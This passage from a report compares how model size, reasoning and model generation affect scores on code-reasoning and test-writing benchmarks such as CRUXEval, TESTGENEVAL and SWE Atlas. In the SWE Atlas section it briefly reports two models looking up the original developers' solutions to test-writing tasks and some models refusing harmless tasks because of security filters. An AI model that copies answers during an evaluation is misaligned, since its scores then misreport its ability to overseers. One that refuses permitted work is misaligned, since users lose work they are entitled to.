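|---|---|---|---|---|
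| LiveCodeBench (writing contest programs) | 55.2% | 56.8% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work in a terminal) | 49.1% | 59.1% | 56.9% | 67.9% |
| SimpleQA-Verified (recalling facts) | 23.1% | 45.0% | 34.1% | 57.9% |

On contest programs, reasoning added more than 36 points at either size, and the larger model led by less than 2 points. The lead was equally small with reasoning off, when both models scored around 56%, so a ceiling effect can't fully explain it. On terminal tasks and factual recall, size made more difference than reasoning. DeepSeek allowed 8,000 tokens of context with reasoning off and 384,000 at the maximum reasoning setting, so the gain from reasoning includes the benefit of a much larger context.

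### When reasoning uses up the budget

A model can also reach its token limit while still reasoning and never give an answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, November 2026) studied this problem. It tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of coding tasks, including both CRUXEval tasks, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per response.

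In the Qwen3 family, overflow fell sharply on every set of tasks as model size rose from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B overflowed on 21.4% of tasks on average, while Qwen3-32B almost never did on CRUXEval or the easier code-writing tasks. Part of a larger model's lead may therefore come from finishing its answers more often, even if it is no better at each step.

In 94% of overflow cases, the model had got stuck repeating a passage at least three times, over at least 2,000 characters. Twist and colleagues always had the model choose its most probable next token, which may have contributed to the repetition. For the newer Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen recommends some randomness in choosing tokens, along with an optional penalty that can reduce endless repetition.

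Reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' scores by an average of 34 points across the two CRUXEval tasks. It also raised Qwen3-32B's scores by 25 and 30 points on two sets of contest programming problems. But two 7-billion-parameter models from NVIDIA often did better on CRUXEval with reasoning off, and reasoning didn't consistently help any model family on easier code-writing tasks.

Twist and colleagues then stopped the reasoning at a chosen limit and made the model answer. With the best limit, one of the NVIDIA models, CodeReason-7B, scored almost 20 points higher on average than when it could reason freely. On CRUXEval, the Qwen3 models got most of the benefit within the first few thousand tokens. The researchers picked the best limits after seeing the results, so these gains are somewhat overstated.

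A model can finish more answers without getting more of them right. Telling Qwen3-8B to consider only key points, such as inputs and edge cases, cut its overflow from 21.4% to 3.6% but left its accuracy about the same.

### Predicting one path and finding another

*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) introduced DexBench, which has 445 pairs of questions about Python programs. For the forward question in each pair, a model predicts which lines run for a given input. For the counterfactual question, it changes the input so that the program runs a branch it skipped. In one example, a loop never enters its `else` branch with the input `000`, but does with `001`. A test writer who wants to raise coverage also has to find inputs that reach skipped branches.

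The table shows single-attempt results for the 298 programs that come from CRUXEval. Magistral Small and QwQ-32B are reasoning models related to the models listed just above them:

| Model | Lines that run | Changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.2% | 43.6% | 13.4% |
| Magistral Small | 27.2% | 18.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 57.7% | 18.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 20.1% | 50.7% | 11.4% |
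| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.9% | 41.3% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% |

Qwen2.5-72B scored within the likely noise of Qwen2.5-32B at listing the lines of code that run, and 16 points lower at changing the input. Both open reasoning models scored below the models they were paired with. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that neither more parameters nor training for reasoning guarantees better results.

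The evidence against reasoning is weaker than the table suggests. On programs from another source, HumanEval, QwQ-32B got both questions right 13.0% of the time in single attempts, compared with 8.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. The forward question also gives no credit if even one line of the list is wrong. The two models in each pair were also trained differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of writing steps the way turning reasoning on and off in one model does.

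### Older models without reasoning

People often compare a large older model that answers directly with a small newer one that reasons, which can be misleading about the effect of size. In the October 2026 results, Qwen3.8-27B trails DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 9.5 points when both models reason. When only Qwen3.8-27B reasons, it leads by 62.8 points on short outputs.

Many older models have no reasoning mode to turn on, so nobody can run this check on them. Asking them to write out their steps is only a partial substitute. Sinha and colleagues found that such prompts let models complete longer runs, but models trained through reinforcement learning to reason completed much longer ones.

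Two models that both reason before answering can still score differently because of their post-training. According to Z.ai, further post-training of the same base model raised the score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks, from 46.2 for GLM-5.2 to 66.9 for GLM-5.3.

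## How size and model generation affect test writing

In test writing, as in code reasoning, larger models usually score higher than smaller ones from the same family. In one 2024 study, this was mostly because larger models more often produced at least one test that passed. Newer models have also scored much higher than older ones of the same size. GLM-5.2 scores 41.5% on a current test-writing benchmark and GLM-5 scores 28.7%, although Z.ai lists both at 744 billion parameters. A change in evaluation conditions may explain part of that gap.

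### Larger models got more tests to pass

In 2024, Jain and colleagues ran nine open models with 7 to 405 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, on TESTGENEVAL. For each of 1,210 files from 11 Python projects, a model had to write a complete test file. These models are old now, but the results still help to explain where the benefit of size comes from. Jain and colleagues report how often a model got at least one test to pass, and how much code its tests covered when it did. Multiplying the two gives the overall score:

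coverage = share of files with a passing test × average coverage on those files

The table shows the three families with more than one size:

| Model | Files with a passing test | Coverage, all files | Coverage where a test passed | Mutation score where a test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.5% | 14.1% | 46.3% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.7% | 30.6% | 50.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.1% | 35.0% | 47.9% | 22.5% |
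| Gemma 2 9B | 42.1% | 20.2% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.7% | 30.1% | 52.3% | 25.5% |
| Code Llama 7B | 4.1% | 1.2% | 30.3% | 11.0% |
| Code Llama 70B | 22.7% | 7.0% | 32.4% | 11.4% |

The larger models scored higher on coverage mainly because they got a test to pass on more files. Llama 3.1 405B did so on 73.1% of files and scored 35.0%. If Llama 3.1 8B had matched that pass rate while keeping its own average coverage of 46.3% on files where a test passed, it would have scored about 33.8%. Passing more often therefore accounts for about 94% of the 405B model's lead. The same calculation gives 85% for the step from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B and 75% for the step from Gemma 2 9B to 27B. On files where a test passed, the smallest and largest Llama models had almost the same mutation score.

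Size seems to matter even less on a smaller version of the benchmark, which has 160 files. Where a test passed, coverage was between 41% and 48% for all six models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Coverage varied more among the larger models, from 33% for Code Llama 70B to 46% for Llama 3.1 405B, 50% for Llama 3.1 70B and 54% for GPT-4o. These differences don't follow parameter count, at least among the open models. Code Llama 7B's figure is unreliable because the model got a test to pass on only seven of the 160 files.

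It is therefore fair to conclude that the main benefit of size was more tests that run, with two qualifications. First, each model's coverage is averaged over a different set of files. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 30.5% of the files, probably the easier ones, while the 405B model's average includes many files on which the small model failed. On the same files, the larger model might have covered noticeably more.

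Getting a test to pass takes more than correct syntax. The model has to import the right parts of the project, set up the objects the code needs and predict the correct result. For example, one file defines a Django class called `QuerySet`, which manages records from a database. GPT-4o created an empty `QuerySet` and correctly predicted the text it would display. Llama 3.1 405B tried to build a real database model and failed. Across all models, the most common error was a test with no check in it, but wrong predictions and tests that ran too long were also frequent. Some of the benefit of size may therefore come from better code reasoning.

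Giving a smaller model more attempts only partly made up for its size. With 20 attempts per file, Llama 3.1 8B reached 23.3% coverage, well below the 30.6% that the 70B model reached in one attempt. Specialization helped more, as Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter code model, reached 33.0% coverage. However, its mutation score over all files was 14.2%, compared with 15.4% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Model size made almost no difference when the models had to add the last test to an otherwise complete test file. No model raised coverage by more than half a percentage point on average. Most of the new tests ran code that the existing tests already covered.

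### Newer models made older tools unnecessary

Researchers built many early test-generation tools around the weaknesses of GPT-3.5. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) checks whether four of these tools still help with newer models. HITS splits a method into smaller pieces and prompts the model to write tests for each one. SymPrompt lists the possible paths through a method, CoverUp prompts for more tests of lines the first tests missed, and TestSpark adds related classes to the prompt.

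They compared the tools with a plain request for tests that reach 100% coverage. The code came from six complete Java projects, with 393 classes and 3,657 methods. Even with plain prompting, software ran the tests and sent any errors back to the model for up to five rounds of repair. The tools use similar repair steps.

| Model | Plain prompting, line coverage | Best tool, line coverage | Plain prompting, mutation score | Best tool, mutation score |
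|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 49.95% | 42.43% | 33.8% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.34% | 41.84% | 36.5% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.82% | 48.48% | 46.1% | 30.9% |

With every model, HITS had the highest line coverage of the four tools, but plain prompting covered more lines. The advantage of plain prompting varied across projects. With GPT-4o mini, it came first on three of the six projects, but on a library from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance it covered 50% of the lines, while CoverUp covered 84%. Konstantinou and colleagues claim only that the tools no longer offer an advantage.

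These results suggest that model generation has an effect. The tools outperformed simpler methods when their developers tested them, mostly with GPT-3.5, but lost that advantage with later models. The replication doesn't measure the size of the effect because it didn't run GPT-3.5 on the same projects. Some of the change may also come from testing on whole projects instead of the selected classes used in the original studies.

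The results are even weaker evidence about the effect of size. OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini has, so the newer model could be larger or smaller. DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama 3.3 70B and has far more total parameters, but the two models come from different developers. DeepSeek-V3's training data also runs to December 2024, so it could include all six projects, three of which did not exist before October 2023.

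How the models were prompted mattered more than which of the three was used. GPT-4o mini covered 33.5% of the lines when it wrote tests for a whole class at once and 49.95% when it handled one method at a time, but the second approach took nearly eight times as many requests. Depending on the model, only 53% to 66% of the tests written one method at a time compiled and passed.

Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring Verifiers*, offer a cleaner comparison of generations, since it includes two Llama releases with 70 billion parameters. For each programming problem, they collected up to five solutions, from fully correct to mostly wrong. A model then wrote ten tests for the problem. Its score is the share of problems in which the correct solution did best on those tests, with partial credit for ties. The two sets have 164 and 378 problems:

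| Model | HE-R+ (164 problems) | MBPP-R+ (378 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.8% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.9% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.3% | 71.4% |

Larger models scored higher in both families. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in Llama 3.1 added 11 to 13 points, while going from Llama 3.1 to 3.3 at 70 billion parameters added about 7. On the smaller set of problems, Qwen2.5 7B also beat Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored highest, at 88.2% and 79.9%. Ficek and colleagues conclude that reasoning can substantially improve test writing.

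### A 60-million-parameter counterexample

*Can Small Beat Big?* (van Leeuwen, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that model size made no measurable difference to mutation score. It compared three sizes of CodeT5, a family of small code models, all fine-tuned in the same way to write assertions, the lines in a test that check a result. It also tested three general code models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family without this fine-tuning.

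The task is narrower than writing a whole test. A developer has already chosen the input and set up the objects, and the model supplies one missing assertion. For the earlier `is_adult` example, the prompt would already contain the call with 18, and the model would only have to state that the answer is `True`. The 541 tasks come from ten Java projects:

| Model | Assertions that compiled | Passed, of those that compiled | Mutation score |
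|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 60M | 72% | 51% | 46.2% |
| CodeT5 220M | 65% | 54% | 46.1% |
| CodeT5 770M | 62% | 53% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 61% | 51% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 68% | 64% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 77% | 74% | 46.8% |

The smallest CodeT5 model, with 60 million parameters, achieved a mutation score within 0.2 points of the model 13 times its size. However, the test left little room for scores to differ. With the assertion left out, the mutation score was already 44.0%, because the rest of the test and the project's other tests still caught many faults. With the developers' own assertions, it was 49.8%, only 5.8 points higher. The smallest model gained 2.2 of those points. In half of the projects, the possible gain was less than 2.5 points, so even a much better model could hardly have stood out.

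The larger CodeT5 models' assertions compiled less often because they were riskier guesses. In one task, the smallest model reused a call from the line above and checked the text it returned. The two larger ones tried to check the type of the object, but used the names `Vector3` and `Vector3D`, which don't exist in that project. The models could read only 386 tokens at a time, so van Leeuwen had to shorten 106 of the 541 prompts. The shortened prompts sometimes led a model to give the same answer to several tasks in a row, which exaggerated the differences in compilation rates.

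The Qwen models did improve with size, most clearly in the share of assertions that compiled and passed. The 14-billion-parameter model's small lead in mutation score came mostly from two projects. In one of them, it correctly gave noon on January 1, 2000 as 2451545.0 in the Julian day count that astronomers use. With that number, it caught 17 faults that all the CodeT5 models missed. Van Leeuwen thinks the model had probably memorized the number, which fits the earlier finding that larger models recall more facts.

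The thesis shows that a tiny specialized model can be good enough for one step of test writing, but it gives no reason to expect the same for choosing inputs or exploring a large project.

In *LLMs as Test Generators*, Silva, Coelho and da Silva make a broader claim for small models. They compared 12 models of at most 3 billion parameters with 6 larger ones on seven Java projects, and some of the small models had equal or better mutation scores. But their software created faulty versions of a method (mutants) only after a model had written a passing test for it, so a model's failures on hard methods did not lower its mutation score. This is the same problem of unequal sets as in the TESTGENEVAL averages. The sizes they list for some closed models are also estimates.

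### How well the metrics track real faults

These comparisons depend on whether coverage and mutation scores reflect the ability to find real bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, tested this with the faulty and corrected versions of 318 Java methods that had once contained a real bug. They used 11 models, two of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 13 settings and about 101,000 tests. A model detected a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

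When the models wrote their tests from the corrected code, the metrics ranked the models fairly well. Zhao and colleagues measured this with correlation, which is 1 if two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Across the 13 settings, branch coverage and mutation score each had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs detected. Statement coverage, which is close to the line coverage in TESTGENEVAL, had a correlation of only 0.62. The number of tests a model wrote was little help in ranking them.

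Within a single model, the metrics were much less useful. Zhao and colleagues drew many random sets of 100 methods from one model's results and checked whether the sets with higher coverage also detected more bugs. The correlations were typically below 0.2, and those for mutation score were also weak. They used the same prompt throughout, so their results don't show how well the metrics work for comparing different ways of prompting one model, which is how the comparison of HITS and plain prompting uses them.

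The metrics also fail when the code the model sees is already wrong. In one example, a Java method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if they are stored differently. The faulty version returned `false` for "abc" stored in two different ways, and a model that saw only this version wrote a test that expected `false`. The test covers the code and passes, but it treats the bug as correct behavior. In this setting, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection, even across models. Mutation testing doesn't work here at all because it starts from passing tests, which excludes any test that exposes the bug.

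Zhao and colleagues therefore support using these metrics to compare models on code that is probably correct, as in the benchmarks above. But we can't tell from a correlation of 0.86 across only 13 settings whether a lead of one or two points means better tests.

Good average scores can also hide specific gaps. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four recent models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder 30B) wrote for 895 complex Java functions. Of these tests, 19.7% failed to compile or run successfully. The tests that ran tried both `true` and `false` in over 93% of relevant cases, but they tried a missing value in only 34.8%, an empty one in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. They also rarely checked error-handling code. Tests for simple functions had the same gaps, so Shi and colleagues think complex code is only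 part of the reason.

### SWE Atlas: test writing in whole projects

Current models can explore a project, run commands and correct their tests before they submit them. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, introduced a benchmark from the company Scale AI that measures test writing under these conditions. It has three parts, two of which matter here: Test Writing, with 90 tasks, and Codebase QnA, with 124 questions about how a program behaves. (The third is about restructuring code.)

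In Test Writing, the model gets a real project that is missing some important tests, and a request in ordinary language. The tasks use 11 projects written in Go, Python, C or TypeScript. One request asks for five tests of the export feature in a document archive. One of the five must export all the documents, wipe the database, import them again and confirm that nothing is lost. The model also submits a list of the tests it added.

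A solution has to pass three checks:

1. **List of tests:** another language model confirms that the list matches the tests.
2. **Mutation:** every listed test must pass on the working code and fail once the evaluators disable the code it is meant to test.
3. **Rubric:** a language model compares the tests with a checklist written by human experts. The tests must cover every behavior marked as required.

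The mutation check is less demanding than a mutation score because it uses one very large fault instead of many small ones. A test of `is_adult(30)` would pass the check, since a function with no working code can't return `True`. The check wouldn't detect that a test for 18 is missing, so a checklist item has to cover that. The checklists average 17 items, though some concern style and don't affect the score.

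In SWE Atlas, models failed most often because their tests missed behaviors, and these omissions separated the strongest models from the rest. Some models also wrote unnecessary tests that kept passing after the code was disabled. Of the models that Raghavendra and colleagues first compared in a common harness, GPT-5.4 wrote the fewest tests and was among the best. In TESTGENEVAL, by contrast, the main obstacle was getting any test to pass. Models in SWE Atlas can run and fix their tests, so more of the score depends on choosing what to test.

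Codebase QnA is closer to code reasoning, but the model can run the program. In one question, the model must determine whether Scapy, a Python tool for network data, recalculates the checksum after someone changes a packet or reuses the old one. Each question has a checklist, averaging 12 items, of facts a correct answer must contain. The model earns credit only if its answer includes all of them, and it fails automatically if it leaves any changes in the code.

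### Test conditions and current scores

Raghavendra and colleagues ran each model three times on every task. Scores are the average share of tasks solved, with 95% intervals. Four conditions affect comparisons between models:

- **Harness:** some models ran in their developer's own harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Others ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that only lets a model enter commands in a terminal.
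- **Step limit:** in July 2026, Scale Labs raised the limit in mini-SWE-agent from 250 to 500 steps for newer models.
- **Access to solutions:** at the same time, it changed the Test Writing tasks, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started to look up the original developers' solutions.
- **Refusals:** some models refused harmless tasks because these triggered security filters. Scale Labs scored the refusals as zero, since users would get the same response.

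The first table gives the results in the developers' own harnesses, from the Test Writing and Codebase QnA leaderboards of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*. A dagger marks scores that Scale Labs flags for refusals.

| Model | Harness | Test Writing | Codebase QnA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 67.0 ± 5.3† | 60.0 ± 4.9† |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.2 ± 5.6 | 63.2 ± 5.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 55.6 ± 5.8† | 39.0 ± 5.0† |
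| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 50.7 ± 5.9 | 59.1 ± 4.9† |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 49.6 ± 5.9 | 57.3 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 45.9 ± 6.0† | 46.0 ± 5.0† |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 44.4 ± 6.0 | 40.8 ± 5.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 42.6 ± 6.0 | 45.4 ± 5.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 39.0 ± 6.1 | 32.6 ± 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 38.5 ± 5.9 | 40.3 ± 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 36.7 ± 6.6 | 33.3 ± 5.0 |
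| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 31.8 ± 6.2 | 31.2 ± 5.0 |

These models ran in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Test Writing | Codebase QnA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53.7 ± 5.9 | 47.0 ± 5.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.5 ± 6.0 | 48.1 ± 5.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 41.5 ± 6.0 | 42.2 ± 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0 ± 6.0 | 36.3 ± 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.1 ± 6.0 | 30.0 ± 4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.3 ± 5.8 | 8.2 ± 3.3 |
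| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.8 ± 5.9 | 13.5 ± 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 28.7 ± 5.8 | 20.5 ± 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.1 ± 5.6 | 27.2 ± 4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.8 ± 5.6 | 13.1 ± 4.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 18.6 ± 5.2 | 10.3 ± 3.5 |

Models usually, but not always, scored higher in their developer's own harness. GPT-5.4 gained about 4 points from it in both parts. Raghavendra and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.7 in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. In Claude Code, it scored 4 points higher on questions but almost 5 points lower on test writing. GPT-5.4 therefore led Opus 4.7 in test writing when each used its developer's harness, but trailed it when both used mini-SWE-agent. All these differences are small enough to be noise.

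Refusals make some scores hard to interpret. Fable 5 scored 6 points higher than Opus 4.8 on test writing but 18 points lower on questions. The lower score may reflect Fable 5's security filters more than its ability to understand code.

### Same size, higher score

GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 offer the best comparison of generations in these tables. Both ran in mini-SWE-agent, and *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* lists the same total and active parameter counts for both, so parameter count can't explain the difference in their scores. GLM-5.2 scored 12.7 points higher on test writing and 27.6 points higher on questions. The intervals don't overlap in either case, though on test writing they come within about a point of each other.

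The step limit might explain some of the gain, because a model that reaches it may have to stop before finishing its work. GLM-5.2 had 500 steps. GLM-5 evidently had 250, since its current scores are identical to those that Raghavendra and colleagues published in May 2026, before the limit changed. For the limit to account for the whole gain on questions, extra steps would have to turn at least 28% of GLM-5's attempts from failures into successes. On test writing, 13% would be enough, which is more plausible. Running GLM-5 again with 500 steps would settle this.

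The change to the Test Writing tasks probably had the opposite effect, if any. GLM-5 ran the tasks when it was still possible to look up solutions, so its score could be slightly too high and the real gain slightly larger than measured.

Google's models show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Flash tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on test writing, although Pro is the higher product tier. Pro scored 5 points higher on questions, but the intervals overlap. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, which probably also had the higher step limit, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24 points on test writing and 34 on questions. A lower tier can therefore overtake a higher one, but the lower-tier model may not be smaller. Google hasn't published the size of any of these models, and Nikolić's estimates suggest that a newer Flash model can be much larger than an older one.

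Anthropic's models also differed more between generations than between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the tier below, by 5 points on test writing and 2 on questions, both within the noise. In the same harness, Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.6 by 26 points on test writing and 30 on questions. Anthropic doesn't disclose model sizes either. Scale Labs lists Opus 5 at a very high reasoning setting but gives no setting for Opus 4.6.

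Among models whose sizes are public, the larger model doesn't always score higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more total and more active parameters than GLM-5.2, but it scored 14 points lower on writing tests and 21 points lower on answering questions.

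## When newer small models beat older large ones

In February 2024, a 15-billion-parameter code model beat a 34-billion-parameter model released six months earlier at predicting what programs return. Such reversals have since become common, and in June 2026 a 3-billion-parameter model narrowly beat a 560-billion-parameter one at contest programming. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to rankings that mix generations. But many of the smaller models that won had trained on far more text, reasoned before answering or learned from the outputs of larger models, so they may still have relied on scale in other forms.

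### StarCoder2 and Code Llama

StarCoder2 is a family of open code models from BigCode, a research collaboration run by ServiceNow and Hugging Face. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, compared it with other code models on CRUXEval, without asking for written reasoning:

| Model | Input prediction | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 15B (previous generation) | 31.3% | 34.2% |
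| StarCoder2 3B | 32.7% | 34.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 34.6% | 36.0% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 48.1% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 41.9% | 43.5% |
| Code Llama 34B | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 46.5% | 48.6% |

StarCoder2 15B led Code Llama 34B by 4.7 points on output prediction, about three times the noise from the choice of problems. Its 0.9-point lead on input prediction is too small to distinguish from noise. It roughly tied with DeepSeek Coder 33B, which is closer to it in age.

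StarCoder2 15B has less than half the parameters of Code Llama 34B, and it also took only about three quarters of the compute to train. Lozhkov and colleagues put its training compute at 3.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. Code Llama 34B took about 5.1 × 10²³, since Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens as Llama 2 and then on another 500 billion, mostly code. Better data or training methods must therefore account for at least part of StarCoder2 15B's lead.

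StarCoder2 7B, from the same release, took 2.6 times as much compute as StarCoder2 3B but scored less than 2 points higher on either task. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B beat it by more than 7 points on both. Lozhkov and colleagues write that they don't know why StarCoder2 7B did so poorly for its size.

### A smaller model that used more compute

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 7B beat Code Llama 34B by much more, with about a fifth of the parameters. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, describe 5.5 trillion tokens of further training on top of the general Qwen2.5 models. Alibaba gives about 18 trillion tokens for the general models' pretraining data. If the 7B model trained on all of it, the total is 23.5 trillion tokens, compared with 2.5 trillion for Code Llama 34B:

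Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (23.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.9 × 10²³ FLOPs

Code Llama 34B: 6 × (34 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.1 × 10²³ FLOPs

The smaller model used nearly twice the training compute when the training of both base models is included. Its 5.5 trillion tokens of further training took about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOPs. That is less than half of Code Llama's total, but the two figures aren't comparable because Code Llama's includes the training of Llama 2.

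The scores also need matching prompts. Hui and colleagues had models write out their steps on CRUXEval, and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 65.9% on output prediction. Setting this against the 42.4% for Code Llama 34B in the StarCoder2 comparison would give a lead of 23.5 points, but that test used the base model without written steps. When Hui and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Code Llama 34B in the same way as their own models, the lead was 18.8 points:

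| Instruction-tuned model | Estimated training compute (FLOPs) | Input prediction | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B | 5.1 × 10²³ | 48.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 2.1 × 10²³ | 45.4% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 4.2 × 10²³ | 53.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 9.9 × 10²³ | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 69.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 75.2% | 83.4% |

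The compute estimates assume that every Qwen model trained on the same 23.5 trillion tokens. (The text of the report also swaps the definitions of the two tasks, so the columns could be the wrong way round, but the Qwen models from 3B up beat Code Llama either way.)

The 3B model is the most informative comparison because it used about four fifths of Code Llama's compute, despite having an eleventh of the parameters. It scored 9 points higher on output prediction, so the newer recipe got more out of roughly the same compute. Within the Qwen series, every increase in size raised both scores.

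The loss formula for code from Luo and colleagues suggests how more training tokens can make up for fewer parameters. For a 34-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, the formula adds 0.004 to the minimum loss for limited parameters and 0.015 for limited tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 23.5 trillion tokens, the two terms are 0.009 and 0.008. The total falls from about 0.020 to 0.017, so the smaller model's predicted loss is slightly lower. This is only a rough check, because both models lie far outside the range in which Luo and colleagues fitted the formula and neither trained only on code, but it shows that the reversal is compatible with an ordinary scaling law.

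### A 0.6-billion-parameter model against 405 billion

In *SciML Agents*, Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found a far more extreme reversal when models had to choose a method for solving a differential equation. Explicit methods calculate each new value directly from the current one. They need little computation per step but can become unstable on "stiff" equations, which typically mix very fast and slow changes. Implicit methods are usually more stable but have to solve an equation at every step.

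The test equations look stiff but turn out not to be. This is a toy version:

y′ = −1000(sin²t + cos²t − 1)y − y

The coefficient of 1,000 suggests an implicit method. But the expression in brackets is always zero, which leaves y′ = −y, and an explicit method handles that easily. The models had to classify such equations and choose a solver. These are the results with a short prompt:

| Model | Trigonometric | Algebraic | Inverse functions |
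|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17.4% | 50.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, reasoning off | 58.7% | 37.0% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, reasoning on | 69.6% | 75.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The smallest Qwen3 model beat Llama 3.1 405B on two of the three sets with reasoning off and on all three with reasoning on. Some of the gap came from the prompt. When Gaonkar and colleagues told the models to simplify the equation first, Llama 3.1 405B's scores rose to 56.5%, 83.3% and 67.3%, and it beat the small model on the algebraic set even when the small model had reasoning on. Llama 3.3 70B, from the same developer as Llama 3.1 405B, came out five months later and has about a sixth of the parameters, but it scored at least 31 points higher than the older model on every set with the short prompt.

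The test has a serious weakness because the correct answer is always an explicit method. A model that always recommended one would score 100% without simplifying anything. Llama 3.1 405B may have avoided explicit methods when the coefficients were large, and the small model may have chosen a common explicit solver by default. Including equations that really are stiff would have shown whether a model was simplifying or just defaulting to an explicit method. The results are good evidence that the models behave differently, but much weaker evidence that the 0.6-billion-parameter model is better at algebra.

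Newer or larger models did not always score higher. With the longer prompt, Qwen2 7B scored lower than the older Qwen1.5 7B on all three sets, with 4.4% against 26.1% on the trigonometric set. With the short prompt, Qwen2.5 72B scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5 7B on two of the three sets.

### VibeThinker-3B and its knowledge gap

VibeThinker-3B is a reasoning model that the Chinese company Sina Weibo built from Qwen2.5-Coder 3B (Xu, Liu and colleagues, *VibeThinker-3B*, 2026), so all of its gains over that 2024 model came from post-training. The team fine-tuned it on worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions. In the next table, LiveCodeBench and OJBench test how well models write contest programs, which is related to code reasoning but isn't a direct measure of it. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions.

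| Model | Total parameters | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30B | 68.3 | – | 73.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106B | 70.7 | – | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 74.1 | 32.5 | 81.1 |
| LongCat Flash | 560B | 79.4 | 40.7 | 81.5 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |

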